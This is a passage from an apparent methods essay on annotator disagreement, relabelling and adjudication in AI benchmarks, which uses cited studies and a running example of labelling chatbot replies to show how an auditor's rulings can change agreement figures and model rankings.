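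The same effect would inflate the agreement between A and B. Suppose they relabel only their 30 splits, and each randomly changes a quarter of the labels, about the rate that Abercrombie and colleagues measured. On about 11 replies, only one of them will change the label, so they will now agree. Kappa for the full 100 replies will rise from 0.35 to about 0.59, although the guidelines are no clearer and the annotators no more careful. The 70 replies on which they had agreed are not relabelled, so none of them can become splits. For a fair comparison, a builder has to mix some of those replies into the second round, as Gailit and colleagues did with their 30 extra texts.

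Interviews with the two Estonian annotators revealed causes of disagreement that were not visible in the scores. One said that several subjective texts in a row had made them look for signs of objectivity in the next one. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so some of their disagreement may have come from the neighbouring texts. An annotator also asked whether "all humans have a right to clean drinking water" is a fact or an opinion, which the guidelines did not settle. The annotators' confidence ratings had almost no correlation with the size of the disagreement, so they did not help to find disputed texts.

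### Asking for the reason

Two annotators may give different labels because they noticed different words. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues in a dataset about how one sentence relates to the next. Crowdworkers had chosen a linking phrase to put between two sentences, and the phrase determined the label, such as cause, contrast or sequence. The researchers took 100 items labelled by the same three workers and assigned a likely explanation to each of the 300 labels.

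| Explanation | Share of 300 labels |
|---|---|
| Matches at least one of the other workers | 35% |
| The text allows several readings | 31% |
| The worker missed a cue, or a complex sentence misled them | 15% |
| Error with no plausible justification | 11% |
| The form made a reasonable answer awkward | 8% |

Plain errors therefore account for about a sixth of the labels that matched nobody else's. The group whose text allows several readings is about three times as large, but it covers different problems. In one item, a man lowers a window in heavy rain, then shows his annoyance at having no umbrella. One worker seems to have read only as far as the rain and chose a contrast, since people don't usually open windows in the rain. Another read the whole sentence and judged the two events to be simultaneous. In a second item, from a novel, the narrator wonders why a man is fascinated by a case,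 then remarks that he and Vinca were never close. The workers had seen at most two sentences on either side and could not know who these people were. More text might settle the second item but not the first, so the 31% is not an estimate of real differences in judgement.

The 8% in the last row suggests a fault in the form. For one pair of sentences, a conditional relation was reasonable, but its linking phrase sounded wrong there, so workers avoided it. Two other workers often chose "no relation" when an item was hard, so that label could also mean "don't know". An option to skip would separate these two meanings, though Yung and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may misuse it to avoid effort.

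These explanations are guesses the researchers made afterwards. Nobody asked the workers what they had noticed, and a worker may have had a reason for a label that looks indefensible. A builder can avoid this problem by asking annotators for a short reason when they choose a label. That takes longer, but for A and B it would be enough to ask only about the 30 splits.

### Splitting the variation into parts

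With enough labels, a statistical model can estimate how much of the variation comes from the items and how much from the people. In Chew and colleagues' framework, the chance that an annotator labels an item correctly depends on four things:

tendency to be correct = the item's true label + the item's difficulty + the annotator's general tendency + momentary noise

Another term represents real differences in how an annotator reads a given item, which statisticians call an interaction between annotator and item. The noise term represents slips. If each person labels each item only once, the two are impossible to tell apart, because both appear as an unexpected label. In the first round, A used "manipulative" on ten more replies than B, but we can't tell from that round how many of their other differences would recur if they labelled the replies again.

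Chew and colleagues applied the framework to a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs of sentences, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later the same four went through all the labels and reasons, including their own, and judged whether each made sense. The model divided the variation in these 7,710 judgements into parts:

| Source of variation | Estimated variance |
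|---|---|
| How strict the judge was | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pairing of labeller and judge | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task's labels point more to individual truths than to one shared truth, because judges differed consistently and some pairs tended to accept each other's reasoning. Their figures support this less clearly. Under their test, individual truths should make the labeller and the pairing matter far more than the item, but both mattered much less. Judges may also differ consistently because some demand better explanations, even if they all read the sentences the same way. The 16 pairings include four in which people judged their own work, so a preference for one's own reasoning could account for part of the pairing effect. Chew and colleagues also mention that shared training or a shared shortcut could make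 two people agree consistently.

Whether items or annotators varied more also depended on the definition of an error. When any departure from the group's preferred label counted as an error, items varied more than annotators (0.55 against 0.09). When only labels that the annotator later rejected counted, annotators varied a great deal (1.41) and items hardly at all. Both results rest on four people, which is a weak basis for estimating how much people in general vary.

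The method is most useful for deciding how to spend money. If items account for most of the variation, money is better spent on context and clearer instructions. If annotators do, the builder should train them together or, if the benchmark is meant to record their differences, recruit a wider range of people. Im's 120 episodes had only two annotators, which would be too few for such a model. A builder with so few annotators will learn more from interviewing them.

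### What higher agreement proves

In *COBIAS*, Govil, Jain and colleagues (2024) used interviews to identify a clear cause of disagreement. They had used a language model to mark places in stereotyped sentences where a writer could add context. Three annotators from different backgrounds then checked its choices, answering yes or no for each of 3,614 sentences. Fleiss' kappa was −0.08, slightly worse than chance, and one annotator had said yes to 95.8% of the sentences.

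The three annotators had been applying different rules. As Govil and colleagues interpret the interviews, one required the added context to describe a realistic situation. Another, who nearly always said yes, required only that the sentence still work as a sentence. The third wanted the expanded sentence to follow strictly from the original. These rules would allow different additions to "The bartender is an alcoholic".

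This is an unclear guideline, and the usual remedy would be to pick a rule and have the three annotators label again. Govil and colleagues instead brought in two new annotators, who labelled a sample and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. They attribute this agreement to the pair's shared background in computer science. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure an improvement, because they come from different people, different sets of sentences and different coefficients. The 0.71 shows only that two people with similar training had similar ideas of what counts as context.

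It is also weak evidence about the published data. The final dataset has 2,291 sentences, which is exactly how many had received a yes from at least two of the three original annotators. One of them said yes to almost everything, so a sentence usually needed only one more yes to be included. The disputed rules therefore largely decided which sentences went in.

Training the same annotators is a better test of what caused the disagreement than replacing them. Islam, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics*, classified programmers' posts about faults in deep-learning software. Two of the researchers labelled the first 5% of the posts and got a kappa close to 0. They then held a training session to clarify the categories, and kappa rose to 0.82 at the next check and above 0.90 at later ones.

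Few studies report so large a gain from one session. However, the second check covered the first 10% of the posts, including the 5% the two annotators had already labelled. If training brought them to perfect agreement on the old half, a kappa of about 0.64 on the new half would have been enough for 0.82 overall. One of them had also finalised the categories before labelling began, so the session may mostly have taught the other what the first meant by them. That is a legitimate aim for a technical classification, but the higher agreement doesn't show whether the written definitions are clear enough for an outsider. Islam and colleagues could have tested this by giving the definitions to a third programmer who had not attended the session.

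*PsyGUARD* (Qiu, Ma and Lan, 2024) offers stronger evidence because it measured agreement on new texts each time. Three psychology students sorted messages from counselling sessions and social media into 11 categories of suicide risk, self-harm and aggression. In three trial batches totalling 800 messages, Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.51 to 0.57. The students and a group of counselling experts discussed the disputed messages and revised the categories. In the next five batches of 100 messages, kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

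The students had learned a rule they could apply to messages they had not seen, since they could not have reached those figures by remembering agreed answers. Qiu and colleagues also take the high agreement as proof that their set of categories is complete enough, but three students with the same training could all put an unlisted kind of risk in the same wrong category.

Qiu and colleagues also set a minimum kappa of 0.6 for each of the 27 batches of 500 messages in the main work. Annotators would have to revise any batch that scored lower until it passed. They report that every batch scored above 0.7, so the rule apparently never took effect. The minimum is a reasonable check for careless work, but it is risky as a target because it requires annotators to agree without any guidance on how to do so.

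A and B could meet the same target in two ways. If B switches to A's label on 11 of the 20 replies that only A had called manipulative, kappa rises from 0.35 to 0.61. If A switches to B's label on 14 of them instead, kappa reaches 0.60. The annotators call about 40% of the chatbot's replies manipulative in the first case and about 28% in the second. Both sets of labels meet the target, so it can't show which set is better, and the annotators may have settled on one because of who argued better or who wanted to finish sooner.

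A more demanding check would have people who did not attend the discussions label new items independently, using the written guidelines. If they agree with each other and with the original annotators, people can apply the rule from the guidelines alone. Including a few items with undisputed answers will show whether annotators are paying attention.

### Two annotators and 120 agent episodes

Im's unusually well-documented study of customer-service agents shows how these problems combine in practice. Im ran 2,160 episodes of the tau2-bench benchmark to find out whether automatic scoring methods agree with people. The two annotators, Im and a product manager at the same company, labelled 120 of the episodes on three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it changed the database only when it should have.

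Im chose the 120 episodes partly by how the automatic methods had disagreed, so they were probably harder than average. The annotators practised on one episode and then froze the guidelines. They saw the policy, the conversation and the agent's changes to the database, but not the automatic scores or the benchmark's own answers. In the first round, kappa was 0.69 for the request, 0.48 for the database change and 0.32 for compliance.

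Im had decided in advance that if agreement on a question was low, the annotators would meet once, revise the rule for that question, and label it again independently. They would stop after this one round even if agreement was still low, which prevents the kind of bargaining that happens when annotators must reach a minimum kappa. At the meeting they adopted the rule that only the final outcome counts, so a repaired error is not a violation. They then judged compliance again in all 120 episodes, including those on which they had agreed.

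The published coefficients are precise enough to work out how the disagreements divided:

| Policy compliance, 120 episodes | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 78 | 89 |
| Disagreed in the more common direction | 34 | 24 |
| Disagreed in the other direction | 8 | 7 |
| Raw agreement | 65.0% | 74.2% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 48.8% | 62.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.317 | 0.306 |
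| Gwet's AC1 | 0.315 | 0.595 |

Raw agreement rose by nine points and AC1 almost doubled, while kappa did not change. Im explains that both annotators used "compliant" more often under the new rule, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and this cancelled the gain. AC1 rose, but for the reason that Vach and Gerke criticise. Two people labelling at random, at the annotators' own rates, would have scored an AC1 of about 0 in the first round and 0.42 in the second, which is a larger rise than the actual one.

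The annotators agreed less often on violations in the second round. At least one of them labelled 44 episodes non-compliant, but both did so for only 13 (30%), compared with at least 42% in the first round. The new rule had excluded many violations, apparently including a good number that both annotators had recognised.

The annotators fixed part of the problem at the meeting by clarifying how the guideline treats repaired errors. But in most of the remaining disagreements, the same annotator was stricter. Other passages of the policy may have been unclear, the two may have differed over how much a breach matters, or they may have made slips. Because the rule changed between the rounds, nobody can tell whether an annotator who changed a label was correcting a mistake or following the new instruction. Relabelling a few episodes under the old rule would have distinguished the two.

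After the second round, the annotators still disagreed on 80 labels across 62 episodes. They settled all 80 by discussion, although they were allowed to leave labels unresolved. They wrote a justification for each decision and kept the original labels. While discussing them, they also found another gap in the guidelines, which did not cover customers who confirm a request and then end the conversation before the agent acts. They decided that the agent must still carry out the request, and applied this rule to all seven such episodes.

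On compliance, 24 of the 31 disputed episodes were finally labelled non-compliant. The final total of 83 compliant episodes equals the stricter annotator's total in the second round. The final label must have matched that annotator's in at least 17 of the 31 disputes, and could have matched it in all 31. The released labels and justifications would let other researchers check how often it matched, and whether the arguments or the person making them decided the disputes.

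Im then checked whether the discussion had affected the study's conclusions. The study compares four automatic methods with the human labels: the benchmark's own scoring, a language model that reads the conversation, the same model with the policy added, and a simple check of whether the agent changed the database when the task called for it. Im repeated the comparison using only the labels on which the annotators had agreed independently. The main conclusions about requests and database changes held. The ranking of the four methods on compliance changed and their confidence intervals overlapped, so Im makes no claim about which method judges compliance best.

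That caution is right, and the results on the compliance labels would be enough to justify it. With the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes, the four methods matched the final labels between 59.5% and 67.2% of the time, while a rule that calls every episode compliant would have matched 68.8%.

Leaving out the disputed labels is also a limited test. It removes the hardest episodes, and the compliance labels on the remaining 89 all follow the rule from the meeting, so it can't show how the four methods would compare if a repaired error counted as a violation. Anyone can start that comparison with the 78 episodes on which the annotators agreed before the meeting.

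## How an auditor settles disputed labels

Relabelling rarely settles every disagreement. If A and B still disagree about the good-night reply, and the benchmark allows only one label per reply, the auditor has to choose. This gives the auditor a lot of power. A and B agreed that 20 replies were manipulative and split on 30, so an auditor who ruled on all 30 could put the chatbot's rate of manipulation anywhere from 20% to 50%.

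### The procedure

Projects differ in the details, but a careful version runs like this:

1. The builder puts every item with conflicting labels in a queue, adds items that an annotator flagged as doubtful and a random sample of agreed items, and shuffles them.
2. The auditor reads an item and the guidelines and records a label without seeing the annotators' labels.
3. The auditor then sees those labels and any reasons for them, without names, and decides whether to change the first judgement.
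4. The auditor sets the final label, or marks the item as unresolved.
5. The auditor logs both judgements, the reason, the passage that decided the matter and a confidence rating.
6. If the guidelines did not settle the item, the auditor writes a new rule and the builder issues a new version of the guidelines.
7. The builder searches the whole dataset for items the new rule affects, including agreed and already settled ones, and returns them to the queue.
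8. The work ends when a pass yields no new rule, or after a number of passes fixed in advance.

Many projects stop at step 5 and break ties one at a time. Suppose the auditor decides that a reply counts as manipulative if it makes a user feel guilty after the user has said goodbye. That rule settles the good-night reply, but it may also contradict earlier rulings and labels on which A and B agreed. If nobody corrects those labels, the answer key will contain similar replies with opposite labels.

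*Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (Berzak, Spadine and colleagues, 2016) describes how students labelled the grammar of every word in the Treebank of Learner English, a collection of 5,124 sentences by language learners. One student labelled each sentence, a second marked every label they would have chosen differently, and a third acted as judge. The team wrote many of its guidelines in response to disputes during training, and added more during the main work. After the judges had finished, the team went back through the whole collection, searching for particular constructions and correcting inconsistencies. The project took more than 2,000 hours including training, or over 20 minutes per sentence.

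The treebank's annotators agreed well from the start, so their work doesn't show how well the full procedure works when kappa is low. Im had a first-round kappa of 0.32 on policy compliance and did something similar on a small scale, when a meeting about the remaining disputes led to a new rule for seven episodes.

### About 2,300 rulings in one benchmark

*AFVE-Bench* (Chu, 2026) followed steps 2 to 5 closely. It tests whether a model can revise a document without mentioning the approach it was told to abandon. For example, a model fails if it opens a new login guide with "Unlike the earlier persistent-login approach", even if the rest of the guide is correct. Two annotators answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 4,204 responses, without knowing which model had written it.

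| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Disputes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the new approach fully govern the text? | 76.9% | 0.33 | 970 |
| Is the old approach still visible? | 84.7% | 0.63 | 640 |
| Is the text usable as it stands? | 83.4% | 0.55 | 700 |

To settle disputes, a senior adjudicator first judged each response with the annotators' labels hidden, then saw the labels under the names X and Y in random order and made the final decision. The log for each decision includes the evidence, a reason code, a confidence rating, any sign of ambiguity and the time of the decision.

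The rulings did not consistently favour the stricter or the more lenient side. Chu gives separate figures for the 2,799 responses in which the user had earlier asked for the old approach. For these, the two sets of first-round labels put full adoption of the new approach at 74.0% and 84.6%. The final figure is 85.3%, above both, which is possible only if the adjudicator ruled "yes" in most of the disputes. On usability, the two sets gave 19.7% and 28.3%, and the final figure is 19.9%, so the adjudicator mostly ruled "no". Both patterns could be correct applications of the guidelines, but they show how much of the answer key comes from one person. This is especially true of the question with a kappa of 0.33, where nearly a quarter of the final labels are that person's rulings.

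### Which labels the auditor may choose

With a yes-or-no question, the auditor has to side with one of the annotators. With more categories, the builder must decide whether the auditor can choose a label that neither annotator picked. Ibrahim and colleagues allowed this in the Arabic anxiety benchmark. The final label matched the first annotator's in 164 of the 489 disputed posts (33.5%), the second annotator's in 245 (50.1%) and neither in 80 (16.4%). If the reviewers had been limited to the annotators' two labels, they would have had to give those 80 posts a category they considered wrong.

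The treebank's judges could also choose a third label and correct mistakes that both earlier students had missed. *OMIBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems that involve several images, lets a senior reviewer keep the original annotation, accept a second annotator's revision or rewrite the content with a written rationale. A label that nobody else proposed rests only on the auditor's judgement, so the builder should record which final labels the auditor introduced, as Ibrahim and colleagues did.

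A fixed rule can settle small disagreements between numerical scores. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of decisions by clinical AI systems, three annotators score each decision and the median normally becomes the reference score. Scores as far apart as 0, 1 and 3 go to a senior adjudicator instead, as does any decision that an annotator flags as disputed. This saves the adjudicator's time for serious conflicts, but nobody asks why the smaller ones arose, so a consistently strict annotator could go unnoticed.

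The auditor may also decline to rule. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents notice a risk and act on it. To check the language models that did the scoring, three people labelled each of 251 samples, and the team later dropped eight. Four had scenarios with no clear user request, and the team removed those scenarios, and others with the same fault, from the benchmark. The other four had sound scenarios but several defensible labels, in three cases for the type of action the agent had taken and in one for how far its reasoning had recognised the risk.

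Dropping an item with no clear request improves the benchmark, but dropping one because two labels fit removes evidence that the categories overlap. It also makes the benchmark easier, so the scoring models will look better. Dropping four samples makes little difference here, but if the company dropped all 30 of its split replies, its benchmark would contain only the replies that A and B agreed on.

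Shang and colleagues also kept 11 samples on which all three annotators had chosen different labels, and reviewers gave each a final label. The reviewers therefore had to judge whether a sample had several defensible labels or one right label that no two annotators had chosen. Readers can at least see where this happened, because the team recorded the final labels separately and left the annotators' labels unchanged.

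Other projects leave some uncertainty in the labels. The treebank's judges could mark acceptable alternatives for an ambiguous sentence, and the published data include them. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents fix software by looking at its screens, had low agreement on labels for the stages of an agent's work. For one label, two reviewers agreed on only 1 of 32 records. Many of their disputes were about whether something was "not observed" or "unknown", which an auditor cannot settle if the record doesn't show it. *CUA-SWE* publishes the stage labels as exploratory, alongside the original agreement figures.

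### What the auditor sees first

Builders often save time by having a person correct existing labels. This can bias the result through anchoring, in which people's judgements shift towards a value they have already seen. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured the strength of this bias in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*.

Five trained students worked on 360 sentences by learners of English. For each sentence, one student labelled the grammar from scratch and a second corrected the result. Two more students each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that labels grammar automatically. The correctors did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels. This gave three reference sets of labels, and the researchers scored both parsers against each. A score is the share of words that the parser and the reference linked to the same other word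 with the same grammatical relation.

| Reference made by correcting | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| A student's labels | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| The Turbo parser's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| The RBG parser's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored equally well against the human-based reference, but each did best on the reference made from its own output. The correctors had let through labels that they would not have chosen themselves. For each sentence, the fifth student ranked the references wherever they differed, without knowing their sources. The students in this role preferred the human-based labels 57% to 64% of the time, so the parser-based references were probably worse, not just different. The correctors also had to delete a mark to approve each word, a precaution against passive acceptance that evidently did not prevent anchoring.

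Two conflicting labels pull an auditor in opposite directions, but seeing them may still make the auditor less likely to think of a third answer. Annotators' names can also sway the auditor toward the label from the annotator they know to be more experienced. *OMIBench* takes that risk by showing the senior reviewer the full annotation history. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) used blind adjudication for the 87 out of 300 wrong answers where two annotators had disagreed on the cause.

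Keeping the labels hidden throughout also has a drawback. The auditor then works as a third annotator and may overlook the sentence that made A choose "manipulative". With only two possible labels, the result is the same as a majority vote among three people, with the third voting only when the first two disagree. Chu's two-stage design, in which the adjudicator judges the item before and after seeing the labels, avoids having to choose between anchoring the adjudicator and leaving them uninformed. Researchers can also compare the two judgements to count how often seeing the labels changed the ruling.

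The order also matters for automatic labels. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents whose tools return wrong results without warning, asked people to check two kinds of automatic label. The interface locked each person's labels before revealing the automatic ones and the reasons for them. Participants then accepted 84% of one kind and 89% of the other. Those figures measure how acceptable the automatic labels look to someone who has just read the reasons for them, so *RITE* relies mainly on the locked labels.

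### Whether to review the items on which annotators agreed

Reviewing only the disputes is efficient under simple assumptions. If A and B each label 90% of replies correctly and err independently, they will agree on the labels for 82 of 100 replies. Only one of those 82 labels will be wrong, so an auditor would waste time reading them all to find it.

Real annotators share misunderstandings, though. Ibrahim and colleagues changed 120 of the 511 agreed labels (23.5%), and 96 of those 120 belonged to posts that both annotators had labelled "not interpretable", the leftover category. The guidelines mentioned news reports under that category, but they also assigned worry about public events to "sociopolitical anxiety", and the reviewers moved 57 of the 96 posts to "sociopolitical anxiety". They changed none of the agreed labels for humour or advice.

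The guidelines contradicted themselves. Both annotators had followed one of the instructions and the reviewers preferred the other, so a changed label isn't necessarily a corrected mistake. The audit still revealed a faulty rule that the builder could not have fully seen from the disputes, because the annotators had agreed on these labels. Since the changes were concentrated in one category, an auditor may be able to save work by checking a random sample of agreed items in each category, then reading all the items in any category where the sample contains problems.

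Other papers also use random checks of this kind. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* adds a random senior review to the referred decisions. In *OMIBench*, senior reviewers reassess a 5% sample of the annotated or modified examples each week, spread across problem types and difficulty levels, without knowing who the annotators were.

### Reviewing only what contradicts a machine

If the auditor reviews only the items where a model's label differs from the human label, the answer key will be biased towards the model's labels, even if the auditor is scrupulous.

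*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (Wang and Sang, 2026) describes a classifier that detects when a coding model tried to use a tool but the server failed to register the attempt. To validate it, an annotator labelled 98 outputs without seeing the classifier's verdicts and disagreed with it on 13. The annotator then looked at those 13 again, with the relevant passage picked out, and changed 10 labels to match the classifier's. This raised kappa between the annotator and the classifier from 0.71 to 0.94.

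Agreement with the classifier could not have fallen, because nobody reviewed the 85 outputs whose labels already matched its verdicts. Likewise, agreement between A and B cannot fall when they relabel only the items they disagreed on.

Wang and Sang then recruited a second annotator and fixed a neutral rule: a third person would rule on every output where the two annotators and the classifier were not unanimous. There were 15, and the third person saw nobody's labels. This time 6 of the 15 rulings went against the classifier. The effect shows in the classifier's precision, the share of its 40 positive verdicts that the reference confirmed:

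| Reference | Confirmed verdicts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator, before review | 28 of 40 | 0.700 |
| After reviewing only the contradictions | 38 of 40 | 0.950 |
| After the neutral rule | 36 of 40 | 0.900 |

The one-sided and neutral figures differ by only two outputs, and the neutral review also had a new annotator who saw the full texts, so the gap is a poor estimate of the usual size of the bias. The table is also good evidence for adjudication, since most of the improvement on 0.700 remained under the neutral rule because the first annotator had missed some tool calls. In 11 of the 12 cases where the classifier had detected a tool call and the annotator had not, the call came after a block of code and the annotator had stopped reading too soon. In the other case, the display had cut the call off. Wang and Sang were right to recheck the contradictions, but they also needed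 to check outputs where the annotator and the classifier might have made the same mistake.

*CRADLE Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can detect mental-health crises in online posts, chose items for review in a similar way. Its builders flagged 131 of the 600 test posts because the human labels differed from the outputs of GPT and Claude models. A board-certified psychologist then decided whether to keep or revise each label. The builders accepted that both models might be wrong about a hard case, which an expert is better placed than most to judge. However, this review could not change a label that the models had supported. If the annotators and both models had missed the same veiled reference to self-harm, the post stayed among the 469 that this step left out. Mixing an unmarked random sample of those posts into the psychologist's queue would have given an estimate of how many such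 errors remained.

### Who the auditor is

The person who wrote the guidelines is an obvious choice of auditor because they know best what the categories were meant to cover. But they can apply a rule they intended but never wrote down, and the final labels will then follow a standard that no outside reader can reproduce. In the Arabic benchmark, the first author proposed a label for each of the 1,000 posts, a second author checked each proposal, and the two settled disagreements by consensus. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the proposals may have anchored the second author. In the final set, 150 posts were labeled "not interpretable", a label the original annotators had used 380 and 296 times.

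An auditor who built the system under test, or who was one of the original annotators, has more at stake. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers evaluate AI, had two people code papers independently. A language model then settled their disagreements, and the resulting labels became the standard for scoring an automatic extractor. The model applied the coding rules "under D.G.'s direction", and D.G. was one of the two coders. The model may have applied the rules evenly, but D.G. had a position in every dispute it settled. Someone who had coded none of the papers could have directed the model without this conflict of interest.

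Even when the adjudicator has no personal interest in the outcome, the procedure can favour one side by default. In *CUA-SWE*, adjudication covered 110 fields on which two reviewers differed and changed the primary reviewer's label in only 17. The primary labels may have been better, but a label that stands unless somebody argues against it has an advantage over the alternative. Chu's random ordering of X and Y removes this advantage.

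A panel reduces the influence of any one person but costs more. *KathaTrace* (2026), a benchmark of stories told in generated images, had three people review all 5,000 records. They were unanimous on 4,101, and adjudication settled the other 899. Under the project's written rules, a record goes to adjudication for conflicting corrections, but also for explicit ambiguity, unsafe content or doubts about rights. The project stores each reviewer's decision separately from the adjudicated label. Many projects cannot afford three full reviews. A cheaper option is to have two auditors rule independently on a sample of the disputes, which shows how much the answer key depends on the choice of auditor.

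A single auditor's standards can also drift. After three weeks and hundreds of unpleasant replies, the auditor may apply a different threshold for "manipulative" than on the first day. Ibrahim and colleagues name gradual drift on borderline posts as a risk in their own review. A builder can test for it by putting earlier items back into the queue unannounced. Chu reports that such hidden repeats received consistent labels in all 94 groups. By comparison, the crowdworkers changed about a quarter of their answers after two weeks. However, an auditor who consistently applies a mistaken rule would also pass this test.

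### Language models as the third vote

The evidence so far suggests that language models agree with people best on items that annotators don't dispute. This may limit their value as tie-breakers, even though they are cheap and can rule on thousands of items.

*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment. It compared a model's verdicts on 100 records of agents' actions with the majority view of five human annotators. The annotators were unanimous on 68 records, and the model agreed with them on 67 of those. On another 15 records, three or four of the five annotators chose "within limits". The model agreed with the majority on 7 of these and labelled the other 8 violations.

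A model like this would make a poor third vote, because its errors on the contested records tended towards finding a violation whenever some of the humans had. If it settled every dispute in a benchmark, the answer key would have the same tendency. That tendency may not be wrong. *ScopeBench* points out that the experts themselves were undecided, and a company that would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a breach might prefer the model's threshold. Such a company should write that threshold into the guidelines, where readers can see it.

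Shang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a panel of five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the 86 samples where all five gave the same label, they matched the final human label 97.7% of the time. On the 140 samples where only a majority agreed, the individual models were right only 44% to 61% of the time. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because models that disagree cannot all be right, but a builder who used any one of the five to settle such cases would still get many of them wrong. Unanimity is more useful for identifying samples that people can safely spend less time on, provided that somebody still checks a few of them.

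### What adjudication does well

The strongest reason to adjudicate is that some disputes have a right answer that one annotator missed. Wang and Sang's annotator reversed 10 of 13 labels after seeing the relevant passage. The annotator had stopped reading early, which no statistical analysis of the original labels would have shown. Builders who publish such labels unreviewed to preserve different perspectives are publishing reading errors.

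Adjudication can also produce written reasons, which first-round labels usually lack. When *OMIBench*'s senior reviewer rewrites an annotation, critics can dispute a specific argument in the rationale. Adjudication also exposes faults that no single label could reveal, such as the missing user requests in *AURA-Eval* or the constructions that the treebank's guidelines didn't cover. For a benchmark that enforces a policy, a logged ruling also shows users how the policy applies in hard cases.

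Not every overruled label is a mistake. In the conventional approach, as *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes it, annotators discuss their reasons and converge on one label, and any label that had to change counts as an error. *VariErr NLI*, the source of the sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues analysed, instead counts a label as an error if the annotator who gave it rejected it in the second round of judging. It counts approval by at least two of the other three annotators separately, as peer validation.

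Before this second round, the 500 sentence pairs had 878 different labels. Picking one label per pair would have discarded 378, without showing which were careless and which the annotators would still defend. The company could add a similar round to its queue. Before the auditor rules on the good-night reply, A and B would each see the other's reason and say whether they stand by their own label. If B withdraws, B's label was probably a mistake and the dispute needs no ruling, though B may just be deferring to A. If both keep their labels, the auditor knows that the ruling will overrule a considered judgement, and can note this in the log.

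### Why agreement after adjudication proves little

Suppose A and B adopt all 30 of the auditor's rulings. Their labels now match on all 100 replies, so kappa is 1. Kappa would also be 1 if the auditor had decided each of the 30 by tossing a coin. Agreement measures reliability only when annotators reach their labels independently, and the labels A and B adopted both came from the auditor.

Some benchmarks report how consistent their labels are after adjudication. Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) had three groups of annotators check the questions in *SafeTutors*, a benchmark of harmful behaviour by AI tutors. Fleiss' kappa was 0.82 for factual checks by undergraduates, 0.74 for judgements of teaching risk by doctoral students and 0.69 for crowdworkers. The annotators then discussed disputes within each group, and a senior researcher settled those between groups, after which 91.3% of the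 questions had consistent final labels. Hazra and colleagues rightly publish the three kappas as well, because they are the evidence about reliability, whereas the percentage describes how much of the disagreement the process removed.

*IdeaAMBIG* reports agreement only from before adjudication. Its annotators agreed on whether a research plan was ready to carry out in 92% of cases taken from real research and 96% of synthetic cases. Reporting agreement from before adjudication is the better practice, but these figures don't measure how reliable the final labels are, because the benchmark uses the senior annotator's rulings wherever the annotators differed. To measure that, someone who took no part in the process has to label the items again.

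Ibrahim and colleagues ran this test by giving a new annotator the written guidelines and 200 randomly chosen posts, without any earlier labels. The new annotator matched the final label on 60.5% of the posts overall, on 75.5% (80 of 106) of those recorded as verified consensus, and on 43.6% (41 of 94) of those recorded as adjudicated, the last with a margin of error of about ten points. The two original annotators had matched the final labels on 33.5% and 50.1% of the disputed posts, an average of 42%. On disputed posts, a new annotator using the same guidelines was therefore about as likely to match the reviewers' ruling as the original annotators were.

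## What happens to scores when adjudicated labels are treated as gold

A model's score on the company's benchmark measures its agreement with the adjudicated labels. Calling that score the model's accuracy at recognising manipulation assumes that the labels are correct. Another defensible way of settling the same disputes between annotators would give different labels and a different score.

### Twenty disputed replies

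Suppose the company tests models that detect manipulation on the balanced set of 100 replies, where A and B agreed on 80. A model that matches 72 of the 80 agreed labels gets 72 points regardless of the auditor's rulings. The auditor decided the other 20 labels, so the model scores 92% if it matches all of them and 72% if it matches none. The rulings alone can therefore change its accuracy by up to 20 points.

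Those extremes are unlikely. If the auditor decided each disputed reply by coin toss, the model would usually score within four or five points of 82%. Larger shifts occur when the rulings match the model's tendencies, which can easily happen if the auditor applies a consistent threshold. An auditor for a company that wants to catch everything some users would resent might call a reply manipulative if either annotator did. If the company worries more about false accusations, the auditor might require both annotators to agree.

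Suppose model X matches 72 of the agreed labels and marks 14 of the disputed replies as manipulative. Model Y matches 74 of the agreed labels and marks 5 of the disputed replies as manipulative, all of which X also marks.

| Auditor | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: all 20 disputed replies are "manipulative" | 86% | 79% | X by 7 points |
| Lenient: none of the 20 is "manipulative" | 78% | 89% | Y by 11 points |

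The ranking reverses even though neither model's answers have changed. Only nine of the disputed replies affect the gap, because X and Y give the same answer on the other 11. Relabeling any of the nine changes the gap by two points, since one model gains a point and the other loses one.

This makes it less work to check a comparison between two systems, because people need to review only the items on which the systems differ. For *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of AI models that grade other models' outputs, people reviewed 183 items on which such judges had disagreed. Replacing the benchmark's labels with the reviewers' labels widened GPT-6's lead over another judge from 14.6 points to 16.0, though a lead that large was unlikely to depend on a few rulings. The paper sensibly calls the rescoring "a sensitivity analysis, not a new accuracy".

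### One set of labels, two references

*Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) measured the effect in a working benchmark of 24,939 customer-service texts in Hindi, Portuguese, Polish, Swedish, Chinese and Arabic. The task is to mark every piece of personal information, such as a name or phone number, with its exact start, end and type. Outputs are scored from 0 to 100 by F1, which is twice the number of marks that match the reference, divided by the total marks in the output and the reference.

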